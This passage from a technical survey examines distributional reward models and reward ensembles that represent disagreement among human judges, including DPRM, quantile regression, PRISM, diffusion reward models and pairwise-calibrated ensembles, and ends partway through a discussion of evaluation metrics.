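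The KL loss ignores the order of the ratings. If every judge gives a 5, a prediction that puts 10% on 4 gets the same loss as one that puts 10% on 1. *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with an optimal-transport loss, which is the smallest total penalty for moving probability between categories to turn the predicted distribution into the target. Its model, DPRM, has six categories that combine three levels of helpfulness with two of harmlessness, and each category has a fixed reward.

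| Category | Reward |
|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | 1 |
| Neutral, harmless | 0.5 |
| Not helpful, harmless | −1 |
| Helpful, harmful | −1 |
| Neutral, harmful | −1.5 |
| Not helpful, harmful | −3 |

The loss for moving probability between two categories is the amount moved multiplied by the difference between their rewards. Suppose 90% of people find a response helpful and harmless and 10% find it neutral and harmless. A model that wrongly puts the 10% in "not helpful, harmless" has a loss of 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. If it puts the 10% in "not helpful, harmful" instead, the loss is 0.35. Cross-entropy would penalise both mistakes equally.

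However, the reward table assigns −1 to both "not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful", so moving probability between them does not change the loss. A model is therefore not penalized for confusing a useless answer with a dangerous one, or a panel that agrees on one of these verdicts with a panel split between the two.

Citing a lack of real crowd data, Li and colleagues used a commercial language model to generate DPRM's training targets. They took 12,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and asked the language model to estimate how a crowd would distribute its verdicts on each response. They then prompted it to vote under various personas and added these votes to the estimate one at a time. The training data therefore contain a full distribution for every item, but the disagreement is simulated.

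### Learning rating distributions from comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues' second version of distributional preference learning also predicts probabilities for a fixed set of scores, but it needs only comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues choose evenly spaced scores and have the network output the probability $p_A(i)$ that answer A deserves score $i$. The predicted chance that A wins is the chance that a score drawn for A beats one drawn for B, counting ties as half a win:

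$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sum_{i > j} p_A(i)\,p_B(j) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_A(i)\,p_B(i)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the response that won. If the model puts half of the divisive answer's probability on a rating of 1 and half on 5, it correctly predicts a 50% chance that this answer beats one that everyone rates 2, and the same chance that it beats one that everyone rates 4.

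The formula depends only on which score is higher, so the even spacing of the scores is a convention. Replacing the scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with 1, 2, 3, 4, 100 would leave every prediction unchanged but greatly increase the variance of the divisive answer. As with the Gaussian model, a single 5-to-5 vote does not determine the shapes of the score distributions, because two answers that always score 3 fit the vote as well as two that are each split between 1 and 5.

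*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies a similar idea without adding anything to the language model. After a prompt for a quality rating, the reward model takes the probabilities that the language model assigns to the digits 1 to 9 as its next token and rescales them to add up to 1. The training loss uses only the first sum in the formula above, so a tie counts as a failure for the winning response.

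This small change matters when votes are close. Suppose ten specialists consider A and B interchangeable and split 5 to 5. If training used all ten votes, putting both answers at exactly 5 would give each a zero chance of winning and make the loss infinite. The loss is lowest when each answer has a 50% chance of winning and ties are impossible. Keeping B at 5 and splitting A equally between 4 and 6, or between 1 and 9, meets both conditions. The loss can therefore be lower for a two-peaked distribution even when nobody holds a strong view on the answer.

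The 130,000 training examples came mainly from two public datasets of chosen and rejected responses. When a pair has only one recorded winner, training mainly pushes the predicted ratings towards the ends of the scale. The gain from giving the winner more probability at rating $k$ is the chance that the loser's rating is below $k$, so training shifts the winner's ratings up and the loser's down until they no longer overlap. Replacing the ordinal loss with the Bradley–Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points across the benchmarks, which is evidence that the method ranks responses well, but not that the spread of predicted ratings corresponds to disagreement.

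An optional second stage labels each response good, normal or bad and shifts the model's predicted probability towards ratings of 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3, respectively. For general data, AI models supplied these labels and people made simple corrections. The stage cut the model's calibration error on RewardBench from 10.6% to 5.2%, but the test compared predictions with one correct quality level per response. If half a panel considers a response excellent and half considers it dangerous, a single quality label would push the model to remove one of the two peaks in its predicted ratings.

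*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* interprets a wide distribution as low confidence and several peaks as disagreement among annotators. But training on one winner per pair gives the model no direct way to distinguish low confidence from disagreement.

### Quantile regression

A distribution can also be described by its quantiles, the values below which given fractions of the ratings fall. For the divisive answer, every quantile below the median is 1 and every quantile above it is 5, and this jump shows the two peaks.

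Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trains a quantile reward model, or QRM, to predict 19 quantiles from 5% to 95%. For a fraction $\tau$, a recorded score $y$ and a predicted quantile $q$, the loss is

$$L_\tau(y,q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 0.9$, guessing one point too low adds nine times as much loss as guessing one point too high, so the average loss is lowest when 90% of scores fall below the prediction. With $\tau = 0.5$, the loss for the divisive answer is the same for any prediction between 1 and 5, so the predicted median could be a rating that nobody gave.

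QRM requires a numerical score for each response. Dorka used 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and code readability, and fitted a linear regression for each attribute and quantile, 361 in all, on features from a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model. Because the regressions are fitted independently, the predicted 60% quantile can fall below the predicted 50% quantile, which is impossible in a real distribution. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) criticize the approach for these crossing quantiles and for unstable estimates at the extremes.

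A more serious problem arises when QRM combines the attributes. A small network reads the prompt and assigns each attribute a weight $g_m$. The final quantiles are weighted averages:

$$Q(\tau) = \sum_m g_m\, Q_m(\tau)$$

Averaging quantiles does not produce a mixture distribution, although Dorka calls the result one. Suppose every judge gives a response 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the weights are equal. A mixture would put half its probability at 0 and half at 1, but the averaged quantiles are all 0.5, so the result no longer shows the conflict between the two attributes.

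The formula can also create a split between judges whose overall scores agree. Suppose half the judges score the response 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the other half do the reverse. Every judge's average is 0.5, but each attribute has quantiles of 0 and 1, so the formula's final distribution does too. The formula is right only if judges who score a response higher on one attribute also score it higher on the others.

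QRM scored 91.2 on RewardBench, only slightly more than the 90.8 scored by ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one number per attribute. Dorka suggests that QRM may cope better with conflicting annotations, but leaves training on raw, conflicting labels for the same response to future work.

### A mixture of Gaussians

*PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) still uses bell curves, but predicts several for each response. It adds a set of small output layers to a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model. These layers are called experts, although they are not people. Each one predicts its own mean and standard deviation, so one could place the divisive answer near 1 and another near 5.

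In the first stage of training, all experts learn from the same comparisons with equal weights. The predicted chance that A wins, according to expert $k$, is approximately

$$P_k \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_k(A) - \mu_k(B)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\big(\sigma_k(A)^2 + \sigma_k(B)^2\big)}}\right)$$

A large standard deviation moves the prediction towards 50% and weakens the training signal for the means. PRISM limits standard deviations to between 0.3 and 5, so the factor that scales this signal ranges from 0.97 down to 0.22. If an expert predicts the wrong winner, training corrects its means and raises its standard deviation.

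In the second stage, the experts stay fixed while a router learns to weight them according to the prompt and any added context. The final prediction combines every expert's score for A with every expert's score for B:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sum_k \sum_l \pi_k\,\pi_l\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_k(A)-\mu_l(B)}{\sqrt{\sigma_k(A)^2+\sigma_l(B)^2}}\right)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the weight of expert $k$. This formula repeats the error with strict and lenient graders. If one expert represents each grader, half of the terms compare the strict grader's score for one answer with the lenient grader's score for the other. The model therefore predicts a 75% probability that A is preferred, even though both graders prefer A.

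Zhou and colleagues interpret differences between the experts' means as subjective preferences and the standard deviations as the model's own uncertainty. In support, they report that standard deviations were 25% higher on RewardBench, which differs from the training data, than on HelpSteer2. But an expert's standard deviation also rises when its training labels conflict, so it probably reflects both the model's uncertainty and real disagreement.

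An anonymous 5-to-5 vote also cannot show whether two of PRISM's experts should take opposite sides or both be undecided. Zhou and colleagues found experts with strongly opposed preferences on RPR, a synthetic dataset they used to simulate inconsistent annotators, in which every preference reverses under an alternative context. On HelpSteer2, which people judged, the experts' preferences were positively correlated and formed clusters. The RPR experiment shows that PRISM can find a conflict built into a dataset, which is much easier than finding opposing groups among human specialists.

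### Diffusion reward models

The diffusion reward model, published in September 2026, can represent a distribution of any shape. It learns to turn random noise into reward scores, adapting the technique that many image generators use to turn noise into pictures.

The first step converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers, using an existing reward model with its score output removed. The remaining parameters are frozen, so developers can compute the numbers once and store them.

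A much smaller network, with about 12 million parameters, then learns to remove noise from rewards. Its targets are vectors of up to 19 attribute scores. During training, the algorithm picks a noise level $t$ and mixes the true scores $r_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$r_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;r_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

As the noise level rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 to near 0. The network predicts the noise from the noisy scores, the noise level and the encoded response. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, computed only over attributes that have a recorded score.

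Removing noise in stages can produce two peaks even though the model is trained with squared error, which usually favours an average. Suppose similar responses have scores of either 1 or 5. When the noise is heavy, the best prediction leads to a value near 3. At lower noise levels, a noisy score of 4.6 almost certainly started as a 5, so the best prediction moves it back to 5, and a noisy 1.3 moves back to 1. Different starting points can therefore end at different peaks.

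To score a new response, the model starts with noise and removes it in ten steps, which produces one possible set of scores. It does this from 32 different random starts, and the results form a distribution from which a developer can calculate a mean, a variance or quantiles. Drawing 32 samples takes hardly longer than drawing one because the computer generates them in parallel. With an 8-billion-parameter model, scoring took 64 milliseconds, compared with 39 for the ordinary reward model it was built on and 48 for QRM.

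The default settings do not sample faithfully from the distribution that the network learned. During training, the algorithm sometimes hides the response, so the network also learns to predict noise without it. At scoring time, the model exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon = \hat\epsilon_{\text{without}} + \omega\,\big(\hat\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \hat\epsilon_{\text{without}}\big)$$

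Plain sampling corresponds to $\omega = 1$, but Wang and colleagues set the default to 7 because it ranks responses better. Accuracy on RewardBench v2, a harder successor to RewardBench, was 57.6% with plain sampling and 65.6% with the default. The default is a poor choice for anyone who wants the distribution's width and peaks to reflect a panel, because it changes the distribution for reasons unrelated to how people vote.

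The diffusion model averaged 66.2 over six benchmark scores, compared with 62.3 for ArmoRM, which had the same training corpus and encoder. More than half of that gain comes from one benchmark, RMB, where the comparison may not be fair. The diffusion model's 78.0 covers only choices between two responses, while ArmoRM's 64.6 matches the figure that *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives for RMB overall. The average gain on the other five scores is 2 points.

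### Made-up targets for preference pairs

The denoising method needs numerical scores, which a dataset of chosen and rejected responses does not have. For their second model, Wang and colleagues therefore assign a target of 0.5 to the preferred response in every pair and −0.5 to the rejected one. They also add a Bradley–Terry loss, which encourages the model to rank the two correctly.

These targets can produce two peaks even when everyone agrees. Suppose the training data contain many similar answers of middling quality, which everyone ranks above poor answers and below good ones. If half are paired with poor answers and half with good ones, their targets are 0.5 and −0.5 respectively. The network predicts noise for each response without the paired response as input, so the denoising loss trains it to produce a distribution with two peaks. The ranking loss may alter that shape, but neither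 loss contains information about how many people preferred each answer.

The gap is also 1 for every pair, however close the vote, because the 273,000 pairs used for this model record only a chosen and a rejected response.

### One score per item

The version trained on numerical scores has a related problem, because its training data has little or no record of how several people judged the same response. It uses the 569,000-example corpus of attribute scores assembled for ArmoRM, which QRM also uses. About half of the corpus comes from UltraFeedback and CodeUltraFeedback, in which language models assigned the scores. About 6% comes from HelpSteer, a predecessor of HelpSteer2 with ratings from people. Zhang and colleagues point out that public preference datasets before theirs either had a single annotator or published only merged labels, so the corpus consists almost entirely of single scores.

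A model can still learn a distribution from single scores, because it treats similar responses alike. The width of that distribution has two sources. Let $b$ be the variance of average quality among responses that the model can't tell apart, and $v$ the variance of different judges' ratings of one response. If each recorded score is the average of $n$ independent ratings, the variance that the model learns is

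$$b + \frac{v}{n}$$

$v$ is 4 for the answer that splits specialists between 1 and 5. If one randomly chosen judge rates each response, disagreement adds the full 4 to the total, although the model cannot separate it from $b$. Averaging four ratings reduces this contribution to 1, and averaging very many brings it close to 0. If every such response has a merged score of 3, even the most flexible model will correctly learn a single peak at 3.

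A model can also make the opposite error and predict disagreement where specialists agree. Suppose half of a set of similar-looking answers contain a subtle mistake. Every specialist notices it and gives those answers a 1, and every specialist gives the other answers a 5. A model that can't detect the mistake will learn to predict peaks at 1 and 5 for every answer.

Single scores may still carry some indirect information about disagreement, because the responses that divide people might also be those whose scores are least predictable. Wang and colleagues report that their model's samples resemble contractors' individual ratings more closely than some simple baselines do. Any correlation between disagreement and unpredictable scoring might not hold for specialists judging clinical answers.

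### How the methods compare

The table compares the compute each model needs for scoring with that of an ordinary reward model. These comparisons are inferred from each model's design, except those for QRM and the diffusion model.

| Method | Shapes allowed | Training data used | Several people per item? | Scoring cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical preference learning | Any, on a fixed set of scores | One label per pair | No | About the same | Spacing of scores is arbitrary |
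| Five-way classifier | Any, on five ratings | Separate ratings of each response | Yes, 3–5 contractors | About the same | Small panels; loss ignores rating order |
| DPRM | Any, on six categories | Distributions of verdicts | No, a language model simulated them | About the same | No penalty for confusing two categories |
| Ordinal model | Any, on nine ratings | Chosen and rejected responses | No | About the same | Loss penalises ties |
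| QRM | Any, described by 19 quantiles | Attribute scores | Little or none | 1.2 times | Quantiles can cross; averaging can hide or create a split |
| PRISM | Several bell curves | Chosen and rejected responses | No, but synthetic data simulate conflict | Slightly higher | Standard deviation mixes disagreement with ignorance |
| Diffusion model | Any | Attribute scores or invented targets | Little or none | 1.6 times | Default sampling distorts the learned distribution |

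The five-way classifier is one of the simplest methods in the table and the only one clearly trained on several people's separate judgments of the same response. The more flexible methods could use such data too. For example, a developer could enter a response in the diffusion model's training set ten times, once with each of ten specialists' ratings, without changing the denoising loss. The obstacle is a shortage of such data. HelpSteer2, the source of the classifier's ratings, is far smaller than the ArmoRM corpus.

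## Sets of reward models that split as the experts do

Most of the distributional reward models above score the two answers independently, so they predict a split vote even when the strict and lenient graders both prefer A. A reward ensemble avoids this error because each of its models scores both answers, and the predicted vote share for A is the total weight of the models that score A higher. In this example, an ensemble with one model for each grader predicts a 100% share for A.

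Halpern and colleagues propose a small ensemble of reward models, weighted so that if 70% of judges prefer A to B, models with 70% of the total weight score A higher. The judges can stay anonymous, and the developer doesn't have to decide in advance which groups exist.

### Pairwise calibration

Suppose an ensemble contains reward models $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ that add up to 1. Its predicted vote share for A on prompt $x$ is

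$$\hat p(x,A,B) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,A) > r_j(x,B)\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if its average squared error against the true vote share $p^*$ is at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat p(x,A,B) - p^*(x,A,B)\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

The average covers prompts and pairs of responses that the starting model would write. An error of 0.01 could mean that every prediction is off by 10 percentage points, or that 99% of predictions are exact and the other 1% give all the weight to an answer that everyone rejects.

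No single set of scores fits the votes in the earlier three-answer example, but a weighted combination of three reward models does. Each model matches one of the specialists' rankings: A > B > C (weight 0.4), B > C > A (0.3) and C > A > B (0.3).

| Predictor | A over B | B over C | A over C | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual votes | 70% | 70% | 40% | |
| Best single all-or-nothing model (A, B, C) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
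| One soft-label Bradley–Terry model | 53% | 53% | 57% | 0.028 |
| Best two-model ensemble | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.02 |
| Three-model ensemble | 70% | 70% | 40% | 0 |

The best two-model ensemble gives a weight of 0.6 to the ranking A, B, C and 0.4 to C, B, A. No specialist on the panel holds the second ranking. Calibration constrains only the totals, so a model in a well-calibrated ensemble need not match any specialist's ranking.

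### How many models it takes

An ensemble with one equally weighted reward model per person would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody can observe people's complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues show that, for a single prompt with $m$ responses, some ensemble of at most $m(m-1)/2 + 1$ models is also perfectly calibrated. For ten responses, the limit is 46 models.

Finding such an ensemble is NP-hard, even for a developer who knows every vote share exactly, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the number of responses. Part of the difficulty is telling whether any population of people with consistent rankings could have produced the votes. A person with a consistent ranking can accept at most two of the claims "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so support for the three can't total more than 200%. In the example, support is 70%, 70% and 60%, which totals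 exactly 200%. If support for C over A were 65%, no ensemble could match the votes. Three responses are easy to check, but the proof shows that a fast check for any number of responses would also solve the known hard problem of ordering the points of a network so that as few arrows as possible point backwards.

Approximate calibration needs far fewer models. If we draw $k$ people at random and give each person's reward function a weight of $1/k$, the expected squared error on a pair with vote share $p$ is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. At least one such draw must do as well as the average, so about $1/(4\varepsilon)$ models are enough for a squared error of $\varepsilon$. Twenty-five models guarantee a squared error of at most 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points, and eight guarantee 0.031, or about 18 points. The number of models needed doesn't depend on how many people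 or prompts there are. However, the proof only shows that a good ensemble exists, and a developer can't build one this way without access to people's true reward functions.

Small panels also inflate the error that a developer measures. If 70% of people prefer A and four judges vote, sampling alone adds 0.21/4, or about 0.05, to the expected squared error, so even a perfect ensemble would appear to have a root-mean-square error of about 23 percentage points. Sampling adds the same amount for every ensemble, so comparisons between ensembles are still valid.

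### Pruning the outliers

A calibrated ensemble could contain a model that almost everyone disagrees with. Halpern and colleagues therefore give each model a disagreement score, the probability that it ranks a random pair of answers differently from a randomly chosen person. A model is an outlier if its score exceeds $\beta$ times the lowest achievable score plus $(\beta+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The developer chooses $\beta$, which must be at least 2 and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the KL penalty.

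They prove that outliers hold at most $1/(\beta-1)$ of the weight, and that a developer can remove them all and keep the average squared error below

$$\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\beta-1}\right)^2$$

The bound follows from the fact that removing models with a total weight of $w$ changes any predicted vote share by at most $w$.

This guarantee is weak for divided panels and informative mainly where people already agree about most things. If specialists split 7 to 3 on every pair, a model that always sides with the majority has a disagreement score of 0.3, and one that always sides with the minority has a score of 0.7. Even in a perfectly calibrated ensemble, the minority model counts as an outlier only if $\beta$ is below 2.33. At those values of $\beta$, the theorem allows pruning to shift vote shares by 75 percentage points or more.

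Pruning is also risky when the outlier may be the only specialist who is right. Suppose one of ten specialists knows about a dangerous drug interaction and dissents on every pair in a set of cases where it matters. That specialist's model has a disagreement score of 0.9, while a model that follows the majority has 0.1. With a $\beta$ of 5 and a perfectly calibrated ensemble, the threshold is 0.5, so pruning removes the dissenting model. Every 9-to-1 vote then becomes 10 to 0. The ensemble loses the specialist's warning, but its squared error, which is the method's own measure, rises by only 0.01.

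The disagreement score measures how often a model dissents, and the pruning rule uses only the ensemble's predictions, so neither can distinguish a well-informed dissenter from a model that has learned noise. A specialist who dissents only on rare interactions would have a low score and survive pruning, but an ensemble of eight might never include a model that captures such a narrow difference. With expert panels, it would probably be safer to use the score to pick models for review and check their dissenting verdicts against patient outcomes before deleting any of them.

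### Training each model on the remaining error

Fitting all the models and weights at once would take too much computation, so Halpern and colleagues add one model at a time:

1. They train a reward model on the vote shares, minimising the squared difference between each share and $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$.
2. They treat the model's preferences as all-or-nothing votes and calculate the remaining error on each pair, $e = p - \hat p$.
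3. They train a new reward model to minimise $\big(e - \sigma(r_A - r_B)\big)^2$.
4. They add it to the ensemble, choose new weights for all the models, and return to step 2.

On the clinical pair, the first model prefers A and has all the weight, so the ensemble predicts 100% for A and the remaining error is −0.3. The second model's sigmoid output can't go below 0, so its loss is lowest when it strongly prefers B. Weighting the two models 0.7 and 0.3 then reproduces the experts' vote.

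The loss behaves oddly on unanimous pairs. If all ten specialists and the first model prefer A, the remaining error is 0, and the loss pushes the second model towards B. If the data list B first, the same loss pushes it towards A. Averaged over both orders, the target for the second model's probability of preferring A is $\tfrac{1}{2} + e$, where $e$ is the remaining error. This target is 0.5 for a unanimous vote, 0.2 for a 7-to-3 vote and 0.1 for a 6-to-4 vote.

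The second model therefore learns to disagree with the first most strongly where the panel's vote was closest. This corrects vote shares efficiently, but it tends to produce a model that disagrees regardless of the question, whereas real specialists in the minority on one question may well be in the majority on the next.

### Results on four datasets

Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of up to eight models, each based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They used MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. From the Reddit comparisons, they kept only pairs with at least two human labels. Some of the judges in MultiPref had relevant degrees. The other judges across the four datasets were crowdworkers, contractors, other human labellers or reward models.

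On new prompts from all four datasets, two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single all-or-nothing model, which always chooses the majority's answer. If a share $q$ of the panel is in the majority, the single model's squared error is $(1-q)^2$, or 0.09 for a 7-to-3 vote. The gains from adding models levelled off at around six.

This is an easy target, because always predicting 50% has an error of $(q - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$, which is only 0.04 for a 7-to-3 vote. Averaged over a dataset, the best all-or-nothing model's error minus that of always predicting 50% equals 0.75 minus the average majority share. The table applies this formula to the averages that Halpern and colleagues report for whole datasets, so the figures for the test prompts may differ a little.

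| Dataset | Pairs | Votes per pair | Average majority share | Error of always predicting 50%, relative to the best all-or-nothing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% | 0.12 lower |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 0.01 lower |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | 0.01 higher |
| Reddit summaries | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | 0.09 higher |

Any reward model paired with its exact opposite, at equal weights, predicts 50% for every comparison. An ensemble of two could therefore beat the single model on MultiPref, and narrowly on HelpSteer2, without having learned anything about what people prefer. The Reddit result is the hardest to dismiss, though that dataset is also the smallest.

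A soft-label Bradley–Terry model, which outputs probabilities, would be a fairer comparison, but Halpern and colleagues don't report one. They explain in their appendix that they treat a single reward model's output as a choice, and so would judge it by regret, the extra disagreement it causes compared with choosing the majority's answer. But the first model in each of their ensembles trains on vote shares and produces a probability, which they then convert into an all-or-nothing vote, so they could have scored those probabilities without any extra training.

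If each response appears in only one pair, a single soft-label model can in principle match every vote share. In the three-answer example, where the panel's votes are as inconsistent as they can be when each member is consistent, its error is 0.028, far below the all-or-nothing model's 0.18 and close to the 0.02 of the best pair of models. Much of the ensembles' reported advantage could disappear if they were compared with a single soft-label model.

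An ensemble of reward models makes more sense if the aim is to train policies. A policy trained on one reward can lose the experts' split even if the reward margin reflects it accurately, whereas several reward models can be used to train several policies that behave differently. This advantage isn't evidence that ensembles predict experts' votes better than one well-trained soft-label model.

Halpern and colleagues also tested how much the models in an ensemble differ by having each model rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed substantially, though least in the Reddit ensemble. Random scores would produce even more varied rankings, so variety alone doesn't show that the models capture different human outlooks. The team published hand-picked examples, including the answers the models ranked highest for a question about whether the Bible is based on facts. These answers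 vary in length and emphasis, but all are cautious and neutral. The team describes such answers as varying "without drifting into mutually contradictory extremes". Specialists who disagree about whether to start a drug do contradict each other, so models that represent them would have to rank contradictory answers highest.

### Why anonymous votes do not reveal camps

Halpern and colleagues do not claim that their models correspond to real camps, because many different populations can produce the same votes. Consider two panels:

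| | Half the specialists | The other half | Vote share on every pair | Answer everyone ranks second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | A, B, C | C, B, A | 50% | B |
| Panel 2 | B, A, C | C, A, B | 50% | A |

An ensemble with one model for each ranking in panel 1 is perfectly calibrated for panel 2 as well. But a developer who wants a compromise that neither half ranks last should choose B for panel 1 and A for panel 2, and the vote shares can't show which panel produced them. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test that uses only anonymous votes to tell two such populations apart must be wrong at least half the time for one of them. (There are exceptions. The three-answer example sits at the 200% limit, and only its actual mix of rankings fits the votes.)

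More prompts don't necessarily help. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population in which half the people have one reward function and the other half have its negative. Since $\sigma(t) + \sigma(-t) = 1$, every pair of responses to every prompt splits 50–50, as it would if everyone flipped a coin.

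Asking each specialist to pick a favourite from all three answers can fix this, because nobody on panel 1 would pick B and nobody on panel 2 would pick A. Using a result from econometrics, Chidambaram and colleagues show that one such choice per person is enough to identify how common each outlook is in a population, though not who holds it. The result assumes an unlimited number of people, sufficiently varied choices, and rewards that are a linear function of known features.

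### What two answers from the same person add

Knowing that two votes came from the same person also helps. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) study in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* how much of this information a developer needs to train one policy on people's average reward. They prove that standard estimation methods can't recover even the variance of people's reward margins from anonymous votes, let alone the average. Two comparisons per person are enough for an approximate correction.

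Suppose half the specialists have a reward margin of 3 in favour of A, and the other half have a margin of −1. The average margin is 1, which in a Bradley–Terry model implies a 73% vote share for A. The actual share is 61%, the average of 95% and 27%, so training on anonymous votes would produce a margin of only 0.45.

Shirali and colleagues correct the predicted share using the variance of the margins across people, which is 4 here:

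$$P(A \text{ over } B) \approx \sigma(\bar m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar m)\,\mathrm{Var}(m)$$

For an average margin $\bar m$ of 1, this gives 55%. The correction goes too far, but the result is closer to 61% than the uncorrected 73%. To estimate the variance, they train a model to predict how often the same person would give two particular answers. If people have stable differences, someone's answer to one question helps to predict their answer to another. The formula uses the probability that one person would choose A both times if shown the same pair twice. When the data contain no repeated questions, the model has to extrapolate this probability.

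Two comparisons per person therefore improve the estimate but do not make it exact. To get an exact result, Shirali and colleagues assume that the developer has a vote from every type of person on every pair. In the example, both types choose A 25.6% of the time and both choose B 3.5% of the time. A wins 88% of these unanimous votes, which corresponds to a margin of 2, the sum of the two types' margins. Dividing by the number of types gives the correct average of 1.

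This method ignores every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly on such votes and converges to the right answer must also ignore those pairs. The way to use them is to train a separate reward model for each type and average the models' scores.

In a test with simulated judges who wanted long, short or medium-length text, an ordinary reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test cases, while one trained on unanimous votes agreed on 93.9%. The team produced the unanimous votes by sampling the simulated judges repeatedly until they agreed, which would be hard to do with specialists.

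### Reward models for hidden groups

Other methods use the judges' voting records to look for groups among them. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) fits one reward model per hidden group using expectation–maximization, which alternates between estimating which group each judge belongs to and retraining each group's model on its members' votes.

They argue against a single reward model because it averages the groups in proportion to their size. They prove a lower bound on the distance between its parameters and those that would suit a particular group. The bound is higher for groups with more distinctive preferences, and it is proportional to the share of people outside the group. For equally distinctive groups, it is more than twice as high for a 30% minority as for a 70% majority. In an experiment on movie reviews, the majority wanted positive text and the minority wanted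 concise text. A policy trained on a single reward produced text that was very positive but not concise.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a similar procedure but train a policy for each group directly, without reward models. They also let a judge belong partly to several groups, where MaxMin-RLHF assigns each judge to one. The weight of judge $i$ in group $k$ is

$$\gamma_{i,k} \propto \eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{judge } i\text{'s choice on item } j)$$

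where $\eta_k$ is the group's estimated share of the population. Suppose there are two equally common camps, and members of the first choose early treatment 80% of the time while members of the second choose it 20% of the time. After one vote for early treatment, a specialist has an 80% chance of belonging to the first camp. After three such votes in a row the chance is over 98%. In practice the procedure has to learn the camps' preferences at the same time, and the developer has to choose the number of groups. Shirali and colleagues point out that it comes without a guarantee of finding the right answer.

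*PAL* (2024) objects to a different shortcut, in which the developer decides in advance which dimensions matter, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and trains a reward for each. It aims to learn the dimensions from people's varied preferences instead. Variational preference learning, also from 2024, goes further and assumes that every person has a unique reward function. Halpern and colleagues note that many such personalised methods rely on latent embeddings, short lists of numbers that summarise a person, and worry that these methods could create echo chambers.

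They also doubt that stable groups are the right unit to model. Preferences change with context, people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and small groups leave little data for each model. It is unclear whether this applies to experts, because there is little evidence that physicians form lasting camps.

Existing data could support a first attempt at an answer. MultiPref has about 200 votes per judge, though most of its judges are not strictly experts. HealthBench has an average of over 300 yes-or-no verdicts per physician, each on a single answer, so the methods above would need some adaptation. The physicians need not have judged exactly the same cases, because a reward model can pool similar ones.

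## How closely the learned spread matches real disagreement

The natural test of a reward ensemble is to compare its predicted vote shares with a panel's actual vote shares. Other reward models output margins, variances or whole distributions of ratings, and researchers have tested them with several measures, which can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

In tests so far, the best reward models detect divided panels better than chance, but not reliably enough to trust in individual cases. Nearly all of this evidence comes from crowdworkers and contractors.

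### What each measure can miss

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model finds the pairs that divide a panel. The model gives every pair a score for how divisive it is likely to be. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair scores higher than a randomly chosen pair that doesn't diverge. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because only the order of the scores matters, a model that predicts a 2% minority on every diverging pair and a 1% minority on all the others has a perfect AUROC, even though it badly underestimates the disagreement.

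The Brier score, the average squared error of a predicted probability, depends on what counts as the outcome. Suppose a share $p$ of specialists prefers A and the model predicts $q$. If the outcome is one randomly chosen specialist's vote, the expected score is

$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The average squared error against a single expert's vote is lowest when the prediction equals the vote share. Even then it is 0.21 for a 7-to-3 split and 0 for a unanimous vote, so equally good predictions score worse on a dataset with more disagreement. If 70% of experts prefer response A and predictions are instead scored against the majority verdict of a large panel, A wins every time. The correct prediction of 70% then has an error of 0.09, while an overconfident 95% has an error of 0.0025. A benchmark that records only the majority's choice therefore rewards overconfidence.

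Two other measures compare a predicted distribution of ratings with a panel's. Wasserstein distance is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, measured as the share of ratings moved times how many points they move. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their mean distribution. It ignores the order of the ratings, and with natural logarithms it reaches its maximum of 0.69 whenever the two distributions have no rating in common.

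The table applies both to a panel of five specialists who give an answer 1 out of 5 and five who give it 5.

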